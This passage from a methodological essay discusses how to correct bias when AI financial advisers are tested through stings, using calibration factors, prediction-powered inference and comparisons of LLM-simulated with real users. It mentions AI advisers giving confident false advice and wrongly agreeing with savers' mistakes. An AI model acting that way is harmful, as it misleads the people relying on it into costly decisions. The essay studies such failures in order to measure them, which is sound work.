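They also showed that a correction can rest on very little data. List and Gallet had found less bias when people said what they would pay for something than when they said how much they would accept to give it up. Only eight comparisons involved accepting money, and two of those, from a single study, had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others. That study had also used different methods to obtain its hypothetical and real values. An AI company that ran one confederate test and one naive test would have a single ratio and could not tell whether it was typical or extreme.

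In *CVM-X*, Fox, Shogren and colleagues measured the correction for the product they were studying instead of borrowing an average. They used experimental auctions to adjust survey answers about irradiated meat, which is meat treated with radiation to kill bacteria. They multiplied the survey value by 0.67 to 0.69 for people who initially favoured irradiation, and by 0.55 to 0.59 for people who initially disliked it. A survey answer of $1 would therefore become about 68 cents in the first group and 57 cents in the second.

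Fox and colleagues took this as a sign that calibration may be specific to the product. The same results show that it can depend on who is answering, even for a single product. If savers who like chatbots and savers who distrust them also need different corrections, a correction estimated from one group will be wrong for the other, and an average of the two will be wrong whenever the proportions of the groups change.

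A later study, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, covers 462 observations from 87 studies and again finds that people overstate by about a factor of two. Foster and Burrows (2017) concluded that earlier research had offered no definitive way to eliminate the bias.

Improving the measurement itself looks more promising. Nine of the studies that Murphy and colleagues examined reported results both with and without a technique for reducing the bias, such as reminding people of their budgets. With these techniques, the average ratio fell from 5.42 to 1.59, and the median from 2.66 to 1.18. The equivalent for a sting would be a more realistic payment page or a better rule, which would leave less bias for any correction factor to remove.

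### Combining many predictions with a few real decisions

Some newer methods correct easily collected data with a small amount of real data from the same setting. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes this for experiments in which a language model predicts how people would respond. It treats the human answers as the standard and the predictions as extra information that may or may not help. The method extends prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining observations with predictions.

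Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give its formula for an average:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(X_i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)\right).$$

In a sting, $Y_i$ would be 1 if naive saver $i$ overpaid and 0 if she didn't, and $f(X_i)$ would be the scripted rule's prediction from her transcript. The $N$ extra transcripts, $\tilde X_j$, come from people who talked to the adviser but didn't go on to make a payment decision. The testers choose $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so $\lambda$ is close to zero if the rule predicts people badly.

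Suppose 200 savers chat and decide, and another 2,000 only chat. By chance, the rule returns "act" for 38% of the 200 but 35% of the 2,000. The 200 received slightly more confident false advice than usual, so their overpayment rate is probably a little high. With $\lambda$ at 0.35, about the best value for the invented example, the testers would subtract roughly 1 percentage point from that rate.

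The extra conversations don't add much precision, because the rule misjudges too many individual savers. In the invented example, adding all 2,000 reduces the margin of error from 6.6 points to 6.2, the same improvement as recruiting about 31 more savers who make a decision.

Published gains are similarly small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. The result was as precise as a study with at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two large social surveys with 100 human responses each, the gain was up to 14%. Better predictions would increase these gains, but people don't always answer the same question the same way, which limits how accurate predictions can be.

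The formula assumes that the extra transcripts come from the same population of conversations as the naive participants' transcripts, but confederates' transcripts don't. With $\lambda$ at 1, the estimate for Adviser A becomes 35% − (35% − 50%) = 50%, which is the confederate figure. With $\lambda$ at 0.35, it is about 40%. In both cases, the uncorrected figure of 35% was right. The extra conversations need to come from uninformed people, or the testers have to weight the confederates' conversations until the advice and questions in them resemble those in ordinary users' conversations.

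Researchers can use the same idea in a randomised experiment. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* analyses trials in which a model predicts every participant's outcome but researchers observe the real outcome for only some participants. In a sting, researchers could randomly assign confident or hedged advice to a large group, record payment decisions for a subset, and use the model's predictions to compare the effects of the two kinds of advice more precisely.

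### Do the corrections carry over?

No published AI study seems to have tested informed confederates and naive participants with the same adviser, so nobody has measured both gaps or checked whether they stay the same in other settings. The closest studies compare people with language models that take their place.

One of these gives some support for reusing $q$. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested models against the published results of an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw only the opening of an AI agent's answer and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Depending on the subject, they relied on the answer 83% to 90% of the time when the opening sounded very certain, 50% to 60% when it sounded moderately certain, and 6% to 15% when it sounded uncertain.

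The wording therefore mattered far more than whether the question was about mathematics, philosophy, religion or law. For each level of certainty, a tester could predict the rate in one subject by averaging real people's rates in the other four. On the published figures, those predictions would be off by about 4 percentage points on average. The best of the models Wang and Hu used to simulate people's responses was off by 22.5 points, although the models were fairly small or old.

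However, all of those rates come from the same 50 people, so we can't tell from them whether the pattern holds for anyone else. None of the participants saw a false answer or had anything at stake. Small differences in percentage points can also be large as ratios. With uncertain wording, people relied on the agent 14.6% of the time for college mathematics and 6.2% for philosophy, so a multiplier from one subject would be wrong by a factor of more than two in the other.

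A model can rank conditions correctly and still get the rates wrong. Qwen 72B ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its rates were off by an average of 30.9 points. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), simulated participants similarly showed the rough trend but not its strength. Testers can probably trust a converted figure more for ranking advisers than for estimating how many people will overpay.

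*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) reports a more worrying result. Huang took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had agreed or disagreed with something the user said, and compared the user's next message with one that a language model wrote in the user's place. Both had seen the same conversation, so differences in the advice can't explain the result. The table shows how often the next message doubted or disputed the assistant's reply, or insisted on the user's position.

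| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disagreed with the user, wrongly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agreed with the user, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agreed with the user, wrongly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

When the assistant wrongly agreed, the simulated user was nearly five times as likely as the real one to object. It often disputed a claim it was supposed to hold. Huang had a language model review 20 such conversations. In that review, the simulated user had corrected its own side's claim in ten of them, and no real user had.

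On average, the simulated users pushed back about 13 percentage points more than real users. Subtracting 13 from the last row leaves 45%, still far above the real 12.2%. A sting consists mostly of cases like that one, where an adviser confirms a saver's mistake, so a correction based on ordinary conversations could fail where the testers need it. An informed human confederate also knows when the advice is wrong, and might also push back too often if the rule leaves her any discretion.

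Huang hadn't planned this part of the analysis in advance. A language model from the same family as the simulated user judged whether the assistant was right, so the two may share mistaken beliefs. Conversations weren't randomly assigned right or wrong replies, so the two groups may differ in other ways too. Other simulated users needed different corrections. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back about 26 points more than real users, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 5 points less. Different teams of human confederates may well need different corrections too.

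Conversion could also fail between advisers, even if the testers sort the advice correctly. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, more investors chose the worse fund when a chatbot promoted it than when another participant did, although a rule would count both as wrong recommendations. A newer model's arguments for the same false ISA limit may be more convincing than an older one's, which would raise $q$ without changing the type of advice. The effects in Google DeepMind's experiments also varied between topics and countries, so values from British savers may not apply to Indian patients.

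Hullman and colleagues object more generally to substituting predictions for human answers in one setting because the two matched well in another. Small errors can seriously distort a result if they are related to what is being studied. In one demonstration they cite, predictions were right for 90% of cases, but an analysis that used them in place of human answers had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Likewise, a rule that is slightly too lenient with one adviser and slightly too strict with another could be accurate overall but wrong about which adviser misleads more people.

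They also describe a way to support a limited claim. Researchers define a set of situations in advance, test a random sample of them with people, and use the results to estimate how far off the predictions are across the whole set. For example, testers could write 60 questions about savings, draw 15 at random, and test both confederates and naive participants on those. The average error on the 15 would be a fair estimate of the average error on all 60, and the testers could calculate its margin of error. The estimate wouldn't apply to questions about medicine or to next year's model.

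For a new adviser, the testers could write down their converted figure before checking it with fresh participants. If they predicted 31.6% for Adviser B and recruited 200 naive savers, the result could differ from the prediction by about 10 points by chance alone. The check would therefore show that the 5% estimate from simple subtraction was wrong, and probably the 14% estimate from the ratio too, but it could easily miss an error of 6 or 7 points.
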